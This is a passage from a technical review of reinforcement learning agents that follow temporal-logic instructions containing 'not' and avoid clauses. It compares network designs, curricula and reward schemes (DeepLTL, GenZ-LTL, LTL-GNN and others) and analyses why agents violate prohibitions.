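Here α is an atomic task such as *wood*, which means "get wood" (F wood in LTL). ~ negates the task before it, so *wood ~* means "get an object other than wood". A semicolon separates tasks to be done in order, ∨ means a choice between two atomic tasks, and ∪ means a choice between whole formulas. For example, the test instruction *(grass ~) ; grass ; (workbench ∪ toolshed)* means "get something other than grass, then get grass, then use either the workbench or the toolshed".

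The agent has a symbolic module and a neural module. The symbolic module is an ordinary program that learns nothing. It lists every sequence of atomic tasks that would satisfy the formula and passes the first task to the neural module, which controls the agent's movement. If two sequences begin with different positive tasks, say *wood* and *iron*, it merges them into *wood ∨ iron*. When an event detector registers that the agent has completed the task, the symbolic module discards the sequences that no longer apply and issues the next task. It also supplies the reward, which is +1 for reaching an object that satisfies the current task, −1 for reaching any other object, and a small penalty for every step on which the agent reaches no object.

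The neural module therefore receives only one atomic task at a time, so it does not have to process "then" or track progress. The remaining test is whether it can carry out *iron ~* after training on *wood ~*.

León and colleagues ran the test in two grid worlds. In the first, inspired by Minecraft, every object is a random pattern of 9 × 9 grey pixels, and the instruction appears as a row of pictures above the map. Because the instruction shows the object itself, the researchers could test the agent on objects it had never encountered at all. The second is MiniGrid, a common benchmark in which objects combine a colour with a shape and instructions are given as text. The agent has to learn what the words refer to, so in MiniGrid it practised positive instructions for all objects but negated ones only for the training objects, much as in the 3D room.

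The training sets contained 6 or 20 objects. Six objects give 42 instructions: six positive, six negated and 30 choices between two objects. The agents differed only in their convolutional layers, the part of a network that scans an image with a small moving window. León and colleagues compared two standard designs, Atari-CNN and ResNet, with their own Env-CNN, whose output has exactly one cell for each square of the map. They call such a network *strongly aligned* with the environment. A *weakly aligned* network has window and step sizes that divide evenly into the width of a square, but its output does not match the map cell for cell. A fourth variant was an Env-CNN whose convolutional layers kept their random starting values throughout training.

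### A test that separates obedience from quick walking

Reward alone doesn't reliably show whether an agent follows a negated instruction. On a map with five different objects, four of them count as "something other than wood", so an agent that simply goes to the nearest object will usually succeed.

León and colleagues therefore built maps with two objects, one worth +1 and the other −1, and gave each agent *reliable* instructions, which point to the rewarding object, and *deceptive* instructions, which point to the penalised one. If iron is worth +1 and grass −1, *grass ~* ("not grass") is reliable and *iron ~* is deceptive. An agent that follows instructions scores well on reliable ones and badly on deceptive ones. An agent that ignores them scores the same on both, and an agent that goes to the negated object scores better on deceptive ones. This comparison tests negated goals in roughly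 the way that the missing colour-swap control would test avoid clauses.

The table gives scores for unseen objects in the Minecraft-like world, with reliable first and deceptive second. A random walker scores 1.

| Network | 6 objects, positive | 6 objects, negated | 20 objects, positive | 20 objects, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-CNN (not aligned) | 3.89 / 3.92 | 3.82 / 3.81 | 4.14 / 4.16 | 3.94 / 3.97 |
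| ResNet (weakly aligned) | 3.72 / 3.42 | 3.52 / 3.49 | 3.30 / 1.10 | 3.09 / 1.26 |
| Env-CNN (strongly aligned) | 3.25 / 0.26 | 2.20 / 0.44 | 5.43 / 0.11 | 4.40 / 0.14 |
| Env-CNN, random layers | 3.95 / 0.74 | 2.23 / 1.04 | 3.95 / 1.10 | 2.25 / 0.94 |

Atari-CNN ignored instructions about new objects, whether positive or negated, and earned nearly four times a random walker's score just by reaching an object quickly. Env-CNN followed both kinds of instruction after training on six objects, though less reliably when they were negated. Yet on ordinary maps with unseen objects, after the same six-object training, Atari-CNN earned an average reward of 2.87 and Env-CNN 1.80, so ranking by reward would have put the agent that ignored its instructions above the one that followed them.

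Results with text instructions were similar but less consistent. After training on six objects in MiniGrid, Env-CNN scored 2.01 and 0.41 on negated instructions, while ResNet, which is not aligned with MiniGrid, scored 3.02 and 2.97. With 20 objects, ResNet scored 5.05 and 0.20, as good as any network in the comparison. Alignment seems to matter most when there are few training examples.

León and colleagues do not claim to know why alignment helps. One plausible reason in the Minecraft-like world is that an aligned network gives the ~ sign its own cell, while a misaligned network blends it with the picture next to it. This can't be the full explanation, because Atari-CNN also failed on positive instructions, which contain no ~ sign.

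The result is an advance on the 3D room, but each score averages only five training runs, and Env-CNN's six-object score of 2.20 has a standard deviation of 1.30. The design also requires knowing the size of the grid squares in advance, and a robot's camera images aren't divided into such squares. On five longer instructions, three of which contain negated tasks, Env-CNN trained on 20 objects earned an average reward of 7.45, compared with 2.99 for Atari-CNN. The symbolic module had already split those instructions into single tasks, so these results add little evidence about whether the agents learned what "not" means.

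### Overtraining and the position of the sign

ResNet's success with 20 objects is puzzling, because Hill and colleagues used the same type of network and scored only 0.60 with 40 objects. León and colleagues trace the difference to when training stopped. They had set aside six further objects for validation, checked the agent on them regularly, and kept the version that did best. When they trained ResNet to the end without this check, its scores on negated instructions went from 3.09 to 1.18 (reliable) and from 1.26 to 1.61 (deceptive). Its scores on positive instructions hardly changed.

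Their explanation, which matches the suspicion from the 3D room, is that an overtrained agent stops treating the negation sign as a separate element and treats *copper ~* as a single name for "all the training objects except copper". This works perfectly in training but fails for a new object. Agents apparently learn a fairly general "not" first, then lose it as they fit the training set more closely.

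The results don't quite establish León and colleagues' further claim that the overtrained agent does the opposite of what the instruction requires. The gap between 1.18 and 1.61 is about the size that chance could produce over five runs with the spreads they report. The evidence that the agent lost obedience is much stronger. The researchers also needed six validation objects, beyond the six the agent learned from, to know when to stop training.

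The order of the symbols also mattered. When visual instructions put the negation sign last, as in *wood ~*, the agent learned positive and negated tasks together. When the sign came first, the agent focused on the positive tasks first, and its training could get stuck at a saddle point, a flat region where small changes to the network bring almost no improvement though much better settings exist.

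León and colleagues point to the length of the instructions as the cause. "Get wood" takes one symbol and its negation takes two. When the negation sign comes at the end, both instructions begin with the same picture, so the network has to use the second position to tell them apart. Reading order was not the cause, because the network takes in the whole row of pictures at once.

Suppose that the network uses only the first symbol of each instruction. If the negation sign comes last, the first symbol is *wood* in both the positive and the negated task, but going to the wood earns +1 in one and −1 in the other. This conflict pushes the network to use the sign. If the sign comes first, the first symbol is *wood* in the positive task and ~ in the negated one, so the network can learn the positive tasks first, without conflict, and the negated ones later. León and colleagues suggest that adding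 an explicit plus sign to positive tasks, which makes both forms equally long, might also work. They report no scores for the different orders, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Choosing another object and keeping out of a place

The instruction *wood ~* is a negated goal, so an agent that walks across wood on its way to iron still satisfies it.

The reward rule is stricter than the formula. The agent loses 1 point for touching wood under *wood ~*, so training does discourage crossing it. But the same rule penalises every wrong object under every instruction, so no object is ever neutral and the agent never has to keep a prohibition separate from a goal. In the two-object test, it only has to choose a destination and walk there.

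An avoid clause such as ¬wood U iron requires more of the agent, which has to apply "not" to wood but not to iron, treat grass as harmless, and take a longer route if wood is in the way. An agent could correctly read *wood ~* as "go to the nearest thing that isn't wood" and still be unable to do any of this. The same limitation applies to the 3D room, where "not" also selected a target.

### Forbidding what the agent has only been told to reach

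*In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021) moved on to real avoid clauses. Its new language, safety-aware task temporal logic, builds every atomic task from a condition and a goal. For example, *−grass U (+axe ∨ +sword)* means "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword". The language marks objects that aren't negated with a plus sign, as the earlier work had suggested. The agent receives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a step that breaks the condition without reaching the goal, and −0.05 for any other step.

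The MiniGrid version of the experiment is the closest published counterpart to the held-out-word test for prohibitions. For example, an agent might have to avoid orange lava after training in which the colour orange and the shape lava appeared only in instructions to *reach* something. In the Minecraft-like version, the test objects were entirely new. Both versions had at least 200,000 training tasks and 65,000 test tasks, on maps of up to 22 × 22 squares, and the agent could see only part of the map at a time.

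León and colleagues argue that a network generalises better if it processes the scene separately from the task. Their *latent-goal* design has two streams. One describes the surroundings without access to the instruction, so it cannot learn that a particular object is good or bad. The other combines the instruction with the observation and passes on only a short summary of the current goal, 16 numbers in the main design. They tested the design with four types of network. Scores are average rewards, scaled so that the best single run on each map size gets 100.

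On the largest Minecraft-like maps with unseen objects, the best latent-goal network scored 65.3, the best standard network 49.2 and a random walker 11.1. On small MiniGrid maps, a standard attention network scored 45.9 on training instructions and 9.2 on new ones, not far above the random walker's 4.3. The best latent-goal network scored lower on the training instructions, at 32.1, but higher on the new ones, at 26.1.

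Both parts of the design contributed. Widening the summary from 16 numbers to 64 lowered the score on the largest Minecraft-like maps from 61.8 to 38.1, and giving the scene stream access to the task lowered it to 44.4. In each case, the extra information seems to have let the network tie its behaviour to the particular objects in training, which is the visual equivalent of learning *copper ~* as a name.

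These averages mix avoid clauses with plain goals, negated goals, and positive conditions such as "move through soil until you reach an axe", so they don't show how well any network avoided things. León and colleagues also state that they did not aim for strict guarantees. If an agent breaks its condition and later reaches the goal, they may still count the task as satisfied by judging only what happened after the last breach. A violation lowers the reward but doesn't mean failure, and the published results don't include a violation rate.

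Control experiments in the Minecraft-like world tested whether the agents were following new instructions, particularly those with negation. Of the four standard networks, the simplest one (a single fully connected layer) and the attention network passed. With latent goals, those two passed again, and so did PrediNet, a network built to represent relations between objects. The standard PrediNet failed even though it scored almost the same on the largest maps (38.0) as the simple network that passed (37.8), so here too, similar rewards did not mean that the agents followed instructions equally well.

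### One small network for each operator

A designer can also build a general "not" into the agent's structure. *Encoding formulas as deep networks* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) gives each operator and proposition of LTL its own small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. For each formula, a program connects copies of these modules in the shape of the formula's syntax tree, and the top module chooses the action. The "not" module is the same wherever it occurs, so it cannot store a separate rule for each negated object. A more direct method computes negation by arithmetic on value functions, so the agent doesn't have to learn it.

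Kuo and colleagues trained the agent on thousands of random formulas and counted a test formula as a success only if the agent carried out all of it. In Symbol, a world that has no map and where the agent outputs strings of symbols, it succeeded on 90% of new formulas about as long as those in training. In Craft, a Minecraft-like grid, it succeeded on 67%. For formulas about twice as long, the rates were 39% in Symbol and 57% in Craft.

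A blind agent, which never received the formula, satisfied 48% of the new formulas in Craft, compared with 15% in Symbol. Success in Craft is therefore weaker evidence that an agent followed its instructions.

The results also don't isolate negation, because Kuo and colleagues give no separate score for formulas that contain "not" or forbid something. After training on 10,000 random formulas over five symbols, the agent had very probably seen every symbol under a "not", so the test covered new combinations of familiar parts. A wholly new object would need a new module, which would have to be trained first. As in the 3D room, more varied training helped. Accuracy on new Symbol formulas rose from 65% after 1,000 training formulas to 90% after 10,000.

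Kuo and colleagues also point out that when an episode in Craft ends badly, the training signal doesn't indicate whether the agent ran out of time or broke a constraint, or which constraint it broke. Sharing one "not" module across all formulas helps only if that module learns the right function, and a failure alone is weak evidence about which of a dozen connected modules was at fault.

### States in which several propositions hold at once

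In the grid worlds that León and colleagues used, an agent stands on one object at a time. "Not" becomes harder to handle when propositions can be true together. If blue and yellow zones overlap, for example, there are four possible assignments: ∅, {blue}, {yellow} and {blue, yellow}. Only {blue} satisfies the instruction "blue and not yellow". The table shows what this changes in an until-type task.

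| Assignment | Under ¬yellow U blue | Under ¬yellow U (blue ∧ ¬yellow) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | no change | no change |
| {blue} | reach | reach |
| {yellow} | avoid | avoid |
| {blue, yellow} | reach | avoid |

The additional "not" moves the overlap from the reach set to the avoid set. If green zones can also overlap the others, "blue and not yellow" covers two assignments, {blue} and {blue, green}, and each further proposition doubles the number. DeepLTL receives such sets of assignments as its instructions and treats each assignment as a separate goal. Nothing in its input indicates that {blue} and {blue, green} belong together because both contain blue and lack yellow.

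Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate addressed this in a 2025 workshop version of *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*. Their agent, LTL-GNN, turns each set of truth assignments back into a short formula. In their example, with four propositions, the set containing {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} becomes a ∧ ¬c. A graph neural network then encodes the formula's syntax tree, so what the agent learns about ¬ in one formula can carry over to others.

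They tested it in ChessWorld, where the agent is a white king on a chessboard with five black pieces. The proposition *rook* is true on the rook's square and every square the rook attacks. The other pieces' propositions work the same way, so several are often true on the same square. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over five training runs.

| Tasks | Example | DeepLTL | LTL-GNN |
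|---|---|---|---|
| Target with a "not" | ¬queen U (bishop ∧ ¬pawn) | 91.9 ± 1.3 | 91.0 ± 3.2 |
| Three pieces to avoid, target in an overlap | ¬(knight ∨ rook ∨ bishop) U (rook ∧ bishop) | 68.8 ± 3.1 | 82.6 ± 6.6 |
| Reach one kind of square and stay | F G bishop | 40.0 ± 49.0 | 86.0 ± 28.0 |
| Reach a combination and stay | F G (bishop ∧ ¬rook) | 35.7 ± 44.0 | 76.7 ± 36.7 |

The new encoding did not improve performance on the finite tasks whose target contains a "not". One of the five formulas in that group is easier than it looks, because its target is *queen ∧ ¬knight* and the two pieces don't attack any of the same squares on this board, so the "not" excludes nothing.

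Among finite tasks, LTL-GNN's gain was clearest when the target lay where the attacks of different pieces overlap, including those of a piece the agent otherwise had to avoid. For example, the king must reach a square that both the rook and the bishop attack, without first stepping on a square that only one of them attacks. An agent that read the avoid clause as "stay away from the rook" would rule out the goal.

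The large gap on "reach and stay" tasks probably has little to do with negation, because DeepLTL did almost as badly on F G bishop, which contains no "not", as on the combinations. Its score of 40.0 ± 49.0 is exactly what two perfect training runs and three complete failures would produce, which suggests that most of the trained agents never learned to stay in place.

Neither agent faced a test like the one in the 3D room. The training curriculum included targets such as knight ∧ ¬bishop, and the test task F G (knight ∧ ¬bishop) reuses that combination. The state of ChessWorld is just the king's square, which implies that the black pieces stand in the same places in every episode. An agent can therefore memorise which squares satisfy which conditions. Giuri and colleagues also report success rates without separating violations from timeouts.

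DeepLTL's 91.9% result shows that an agent can handle "bishop and not pawn" without representing "not", because the automaton already specifies which assignments satisfy the formula. The agent still has to generalise over the sets of assignments it receives. A held-out test would use {yellow} only as something to reach during training, then put it in the avoid set.

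## Why do rewards and training formulas underweight avoidance?

An agent can interpret ¬yellow correctly and still enter yellow, because training may have taught it that the risk is worth taking. The agent learns the behaviour that earns the most reward on average across its training formulas, even if that behaviour violates some of them. It can therefore learn to give avoidance too little weight if the penalty for a violation is too small or if the training formulas seldom forbid much.

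A short calculation shows that the usual reward allows deliberate risk-taking. It is much less clear how many of the recorded violations come from such risk-taking, and the evidence about training formulas is even weaker.

### The price of a violation

DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate) uses the same 1, −1 and 0 reward as LTL2Action (Vaezipoor and colleagues), but applies it to a random reach-avoid sequence drawn at the start of each training episode instead of to the formula itself. The agent receives 1 only after finishing every stage, and −1 as soon as it produces an assignment in the current avoid set. This is slightly stricter than many formulas, because a breach at a late stage ends the episode even where the formula would let the agent go back and try again.

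A violation ends the episode, so the agent receives the penalty and loses any reward it could still have earned. A guaranteed violation is never worthwhile under this scheme, because an agent that stands still until the time limit gets 0. However, the discount factor can make a small risk of violation worthwhile.

Suppose that a robot in ZoneEnv, where γ = 0.998, has two ways to reach blue. The direct route takes 150 steps and passes close to yellow, with a probability p of entering it at step 75. The detour takes 300 steps and is perfectly safe. The expected returns are:

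direct route: (1 − p)γ¹⁵⁰ − pγ⁷⁵ ≈ 0.741(1 − p) − 0.861p

detour: γ³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.548

The direct route has the higher return whenever

p < (0.741 − 0.548) / (0.741 + 0.861) ≈ 0.12

An agent that maximises its return would therefore accept a risk of up to 12% to save 150 steps. If violations ended the episode but carried no penalty, it would accept up to 26%. Lowering the risk it accepts to 1% would require a penalty of about 21.

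The table shows the same calculation for safe routes of other lengths. Each entry is the highest risk at which the 150-step direct route still has a higher return than the safe route.

| Length of the safe route | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 steps | 3.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 200 steps | 9.5% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| 300 steps | 26% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 600 steps | 59% | 27% | 2.3% |

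A single zone seldom forces a robot to double its route, so the first two rows are probably more typical of ZoneEnv. In the worst case, no route is safe, and the alternative to the direct route is to stand still for a return of 0. With a penalty of 1, the direct route is then better whenever p is below 0.46.

Discounting alone causes the trade-off. With γ = 1, both routes would be worth 1 on success, so the detour would be better for any p above zero. With γ = 0.9999, the tolerance in the main example falls from 12% to 0.7%.

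A much larger penalty could stop the agent from learning to reach anything, even though it looks like the simplest remedy. With a penalty of 21 and no safe route, standing still has a higher expected return than taking the direct route once the risk of entering a zone exceeds about 4%. An untrained robot enters zones far more often than that, so it might learn to stay put before it learns to steer. This is one reason to impose avoidance as a constraint instead of penalizing violations.

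Under other reward schemes, some violations can increase an agent's total reward. The safety-aware agents of León, Shanahan and Belardinelli lose 1 point for a step that breaks the condition and 0.05 for an ordinary step, and a violation doesn't count as failure. Ignoring discounting, crossing one forbidden square instead of an ordinary one loses the same reward as taking 19 extra steps, so the agent gets more reward by crossing if the detour adds more than 19 steps.

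### What a trade-off would look like

An agent that trades risk for speed does respond to its avoid clause. It takes the direct route only when the risk is low enough, whereas without the clause it would always take that route. On identical layouts, adding the clause would reduce its entries into yellow but not eliminate them, which is also what we would see from an agent that tries to avoid yellow but steers badly.

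An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the length of the safe route while keeping the gap beside the yellow zone the same, for instance by moving other forbidden zones. An agent that trades safety for a shorter path should take the gap more often as the safe route gets longer, whereas bad cornering on the safe route should not produce that change.

Discounting explains less in LetterWorld. The agent has exact control and sees the whole grid, so each route has a violation risk of either 0 or 1, and a certain violation never increases the reward. A policy that maximised this reward would therefore break no avoid clause unless forbidden letters left the agent no safe route. LTL2Action's frequent violations on φ8 must come from failing to learn the best policy for its reward rather than from the reward itself.

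However, these agents use stochastic policies in training, and the training method adds a small bonus for staying random, so an agent on a square beside a forbidden letter has some risk of stepping onto the letter by accident. With a discount factor of γ = 0.94, an agent that could reach its goal in four steps through such a square, or in six steps by a safe route, would accept a risk of up to about 5%, assuming the slip comes at step 2.

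### Is DeepLTL trading safety for speed?

Step counts offer some support for the idea. On the four easier ZoneEnv formulas, φ9 to φ12, Guo and colleagues found that successful runs were 12% to 14% shorter for DeepLTL, which has the penalty, than for GenZ-LTL, which has the constraint. DeepLTL also broke these formulas more often, in 1% to 9% of episodes compared with 0% to 2% for GenZ-LTL. Both differences are what we would expect from the calculation.

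The same figures also show that the trade was a bad one by DeepLTL's own reward. On φ10, ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green), DeepLTL succeeded in 88% of episodes, took 222 steps on average when it did, and violated the formula in 9%. GenZ-LTL's figures were 97%, 253 steps and 2%. If violations come at around step 100, the returns are roughly:

DeepLTL: 0.88 × 0.998²²² − 0.09 × 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49

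GenZ-LTL: 0.97 × 0.998²⁵³ − 0.02 × 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57

GenZ-LTL's slower, safer driving would have earned more under the reward that DeepLTL trained on. On φ15, GenZ-LTL was both faster (388 steps against 524) and safer. DeepLTL could have raised its return by violating less. How much a violation reduces the return cannot by itself explain why it didn't, and most of the gap seems to come from incomplete learning.

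The comparison is limited because GenZ-LTL also receives simplified observations, which make a good policy easier to find, and because a still faster and riskier policy might beat both agents. But it does show that an agent can fail to find safe behaviour even when that behaviour earns more reward than risky behaviour.

Training may underweight avoidance partly because penalties are rare. In ZoneEnv, each update of DeepLTL's policy uses 16 parallel simulations of 4,096 steps, or 65,536 steps in total. If an episode lasts about 250 steps, that is roughly 260 episodes. Once the violation rate has fallen to 2%, about five of them contain a −1, while most of the others contain a +1. Narrowly avoiding a violation earns the same reward as staying far from one, so episodes without violations give the agent little information about how close it came. The learned value function reduces this problem,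 because it assigns lower values to states from which violations have followed. None of the papers measures how much the scarcity of penalties matters.

### Removing the charge for time

*Eventual discounting*, which Voloshin, Verma and Yue proposed in 2023, removes the incentive to hurry. It discounts a reward by the number of times the agent has visited an accepting node of the automaton and ignores the steps in between. Reaching blue under ¬yellow U blue is then worth the same after 150 steps as after 300, so the safe detour has a higher expected return whenever the direct route carries any risk.

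Jackermeier and Abate illustrate the difference with a choice between two actions. Action *a* always leads to an endless loop that visits an accepting node on every second step. Action *b* leads with probability 0.99 to a loop that visits one on every step, and with probability 0.01 to a dead end. Under ordinary discounting with γ = 0.998, the return is 1/(1 − γ²), or about 250, for *a* and 0.99/(1 − γ), or 495, for *b*. Action *b* has nearly twice the return, despite the risk of failure, because its rewards come twice as often. Eventual discounting applies the discount per visit instead of per step, so *a* comes out 1% ahead.

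Repeating tasks such as "keep visiting blue, yellow and green, and never enter magenta" have the same structure. A policy that passes close to magenta may complete cycles faster, and ordinary discounting rewards that speed.

Jackermeier and Abate also extend a guarantee by Voloshin and colleagues to agents that handle many formulas. If an agent maximises its return under eventual discounting, its average probability of satisfying the formula falls short of the best possible by at most

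2 ln(1/γ) × O

where O is the largest number of accepting visits that any policy makes, on average, in runs that end up failing. For ¬yellow U blue, a failing run never reaches an accepting node, so O is 0 and the agent loses nothing. For a task that repeats for ever, a robot might complete 30 cycles before it enters magenta. With γ = 0.998 and O = 30, the shortfall could be as large as 12 percentage points. A value of γ closer to 1 tightens the bound.

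Under eventual discounting, a robot that circles for 900 steps before going to blue earns as much reward as one that goes straight there, so training does not discourage delay. In tests with a step limit, some violations might just become timeouts. Jackermeier and Abate kept ordinary discounting for DeepLTL because they prefer efficient policies, "even if their overall satisfaction probability might be slightly reduced". They describe how to add eventual discounting to DeepLTL but leave the experiment for future work, so its effect on DeepLTL's violation rate is unknown.

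### Why "never" is hard to reward

A global avoid clause such as G ¬yellow can become false but never true. Under the reward scheme of Vaezipoor and colleagues, an agent that skilfully avoids yellow for a thousand steps therefore receives 0, the same as an agent that stays in a corner for a thousand steps.

When the formula adds a goal, as in F blue ∧ G ¬yellow, reaching blue also earns 0 because G ¬yellow is still outstanding. The highest available return is 0, and an agent can get it by staying away from yellow and never going to blue. For this formula, the scheme therefore puts all the weight on avoidance and none on the goal.

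Vaezipoor and colleagues acknowledge that some formulas, such as GF green, give their agent no meaningful reward signal because no finite run can confirm or refute them. They suggest giving a reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million. This would require a different discount factor, because with γ = 0.998 a reward 1,000 steps away is discounted to about 0.14 of its value, and one a million steps away to practically nothing.

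DeepLTL avoids the difficulty by training only on finite sequences, so the agent never trains on a requirement to avoid something forever. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the end of a sequence. At test time, an endless task produces an endless sequence, which Jackermeier and Abate cut off after a fixed number of loops. The clause G ¬magenta ("never magenta") then puts magenta in the avoid set of every stage, and the agent handles it as a chain of until-type clauses.

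This works, but the reward no longer reflects how risk accumulates over a long episode. A 3% risk of violation per cycle, like DeepLTL's estimated risk on ψ5, lowers the success rate on a single cycle by only three percentage points, so an agent gains little in training by removing it.

### What the learnability theorem does and doesn't explain

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that no learning algorithm can offer a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee for formulas like G ¬yellow. An algorithm with this guarantee will, in any environment, very likely find a policy close to the best one within a number of steps that can be calculated in advance. That number may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the environment's unknown transition probabilities.

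The theorem is that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if it is *finitary*, which means that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. For example, a ∧ X a ("*a* holds now and at the next step") is finitary because two steps settle it. But G ¬yellow ("yellow never holds") is not finitary, because yellow could still occur after any number of steps.

Yang and colleagues explain the idea with two small environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. One action moves it to a good state h with a small probability p, and the other moves it to a bad state q with the same probability. Either action otherwise leaves it in g. The environments differ only in which action does which, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

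If the task is G ¬q, "never reach q", the right action always succeeds and the wrong one eventually fails. But until the agent has seen a move out of g, it can't tell the actions apart and can only guess. The chance of seeing such a move within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a billion and N is 15 million, the training budget in most of the comparisons above, the bound is about 1.5%. For any N, a small enough p makes the chance negligible.

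The theorem's limit on learnability applies to reaching goals as well as to avoidance. Yang and colleagues use the same two environments to show that F h, "eventually reach h", has the same problem. The formula ¬yellow U blue isn't finitary either, since no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it has been satisfied. Nearly every task in this field falls outside the learnable class, including the ones that agents perform well, so the theorem cannot explain why an agent would reach its goals better than it avoids forbidden zones.

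It is also a worst-case result. The two environments are difficult because the informative event almost never happens, whereas a robot in ZoneEnv detects the yellow zones with its lidar and often runs into them early in training. Yang and colleagues list extra assumptions about the environment as one way to recover guarantees. Another is to put a deadline in the formula. "Stay out of yellow for the next 1,000 steps" is finitary, and it is close to what a test with a step limit measures.

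Yang and colleagues call F blue a *guarantee* formula because a finite run can prove it but never refute it. G ¬yellow is a *safety* formula, which a finite run can refute but never prove. A reward that depends on proof and refutation can therefore give +1 but never −1 for a guarantee formula, and the reverse for a safety formula.

Designers who want a reward for endless tasks therefore use a substitute for the formula. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several methods that turn the formula into a reward-giving automaton with extra parameters. The best policy for the automaton becomes the best policy for the formula only in a limit that the parameters can never reach. Eventual discounting seems to have the same problem on endless tasks, since its bound shrinks to zero only as γ approaches 1. The translation can also be wrong, as Hahn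 and colleagues showed in 2019 with counterexamples to the first such scheme, which Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014.

### How often training formulas forbid anything

Even a well-chosen penalty has no effect in episodes whose formula forbids nothing. The mix of training formulas determines how often an agent faces a prohibition and how large the avoid sets are when it does.

LTL2Action draws a new formula in every training episode, from sets of up to about 10³⁹ tasks. When Jackermeier and Abate trained it as a baseline, they followed Vaezipoor and colleagues and drew only what they call reach/avoid tasks. In their paper these have two forms:

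- F (p₁ ∧ (F p₂ ∧ (F p₃))), which asks for three things in order and forbids nothing;
- ¬p₁ U (p₂ ∧ (¬p₃ U p₄)), which has two stages and forbids one thing in each.

If the training tasks had the same two forms, LTL2Action's training included no formulas with two propositions under one "not", such as ¬(f ∨ g) U a, but its tests did.

Guo and colleagues used LTL2Action's official code, presumably with a similar sampler. Nine of their sixteen finite formulas can be violated in finite time. Five of these forbid one thing at a time (φ2, φ3, φ9, φ11 and φ12), and the other four forbid two or three things at once in the first stage (φ7, φ8, φ10 and φ15). The table groups the nine formulas by the size of the avoid set and gives the mean violation rate for each group.

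| Agent | One thing forbidden at a time | Two or three forbidden at once |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| DeepLTL | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.00 | 0.01 |

LTL2Action's rate is nearly four times as high in the second group. This could be an effect of the training mix, since an agent that had only learned to handle single prohibitions would be expected to do worse there, but the comparison gives little reason to prefer that explanation. An agent that ignored avoid clauses would also do about twice as badly with twice as many squares to hit, and the second group contains longer formulas. DeepLTL's rate triples too, even though its training included larger avoid sets.

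### DeepLTL's curricula

DeepLTL trains on a curriculum, a series of stages that get harder as the agent improves. Jackermeier and Abate designed a different curriculum for each world.

In LetterWorld, the agent has to avoid something from the first stage, where each task has one letter to reach and one to avoid, such as "reach *a*, avoid *b*". The second stage allows up to two assignments in the reach set and two in the avoid set, and the third chains two such steps. The last stage has three steps, each with up to two assignments to reach and three to avoid.

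The agent leaves the first stage once it satisfies 95% of its tasks, which requires little avoidance. By the earlier estimate, an agent that took the shortest routes and ignored forbidden letters would satisfy about 93%. To reach 95%, it would need to avoid only about a third of the forbidden letters in its way.

The ZoneEnv curriculum starts with sequences of one or two goals and empty avoid sets. It then adds zones to avoid, still in sequences of up to two steps, followed by larger sets and tasks that require the robot to stay in a zone. The robot therefore learns to drive straight to a colour before it has any reason to drive around one. This order could leave a lasting habit of taking the shortest path, but it could equally help, because the robot has to be able to steer before it can avoid anything.

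GenZ-LTL has no curriculum. Guo and colleagues list every feasible pair of one assignment to reach and a set to avoid, and sample from the list uniformly. In LetterWorld, where at most one letter is true at a time, each goal letter leaves 11 others, and any subset of them can be the avoid set, ignoring the label for a blank square. These 2¹¹ = 2,048 subsets contain 5.5 letters on average, and only 232 of them (11%) contain three or fewer. About 89% of GenZ-LTL's LetterWorld training therefore used avoid sets larger than any in DeepLTL's training.

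The ZoneEnv results count against the idea that GenZ-LTL avoids better mainly because it practised more avoidance. ZoneEnv has four colours, so each goal leaves only three others, and GenZ-LTL's training avoid sets contain 1.5 colours on average, with one in eight empty. The two agents' training avoid sets are therefore probably much closer in size in ZoneEnv than in LetterWorld. If the size of these sets were the main cause, the gap in violation rates should be larger in LetterWorld, but it is far larger in ZoneEnv. On tasks that repeat forever, DeepLTL's violation rates exceeded GenZ-LTL's by less than 10 percentage points in LetterWorld, but by more than 30 on the two cycling tasks in ZoneEnv. Continuous driving, the reach-only start and the constraint all remain possible causes.

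### The formula with five forbidden letters

DeepLTL succeeds 82% of the time on the formula that forbids five letters before its first goal. Its training curriculum stopped at three forbidden letters, so this result looks like direct evidence for the training-mix explanation.

However, five forbidden letters also make the map harder for any agent. Ten of the 49 squares are off limits, compared with at most six in training, so the agent has to take longer and more crooked routes. A typical square has nearly one forbidden neighbour, and because Jackermeier and Abate used stochastic execution in LetterWorld, every step beside a forbidden letter carried some risk of slipping onto it. They attribute a formula's difficulty mainly to the environment's dynamics, and do not claim that the training mix caused this result.

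The success rate also does not show how the agent failed. If most failures are timeouts, DeepLTL is hesitating or getting stuck, which is a very different weakness from entering forbidden squares.

It would be more informative to measure the violation rate for formulas that forbid from one to eight letters. Each added forbidden square makes the map harder, which should raise the rate smoothly. If the curriculum's limit on forbidden letters also matters, the rate should jump between three letters and four, and retraining DeepLTL with up to eight forbidden letters in its last stage should remove the jump.

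### Violation rates fall during training

Guo and colleagues tracked violation rates and success on reach-only tasks during training, on tasks of length three with five trained copies per agent. The baselines' violation rates fell, which suggests that the ±1 reward taught agents something about avoidance. They point out that the formula includes the prohibition, so an agent that learns to satisfy the formula also learns to be safer. This fits poorly with their earlier statement that a negative reward at the end of a failed episode is "ineffective in achieving safety". Their curves support the weaker claim that the penalty reduces violations but leaves some that the constraint removes.

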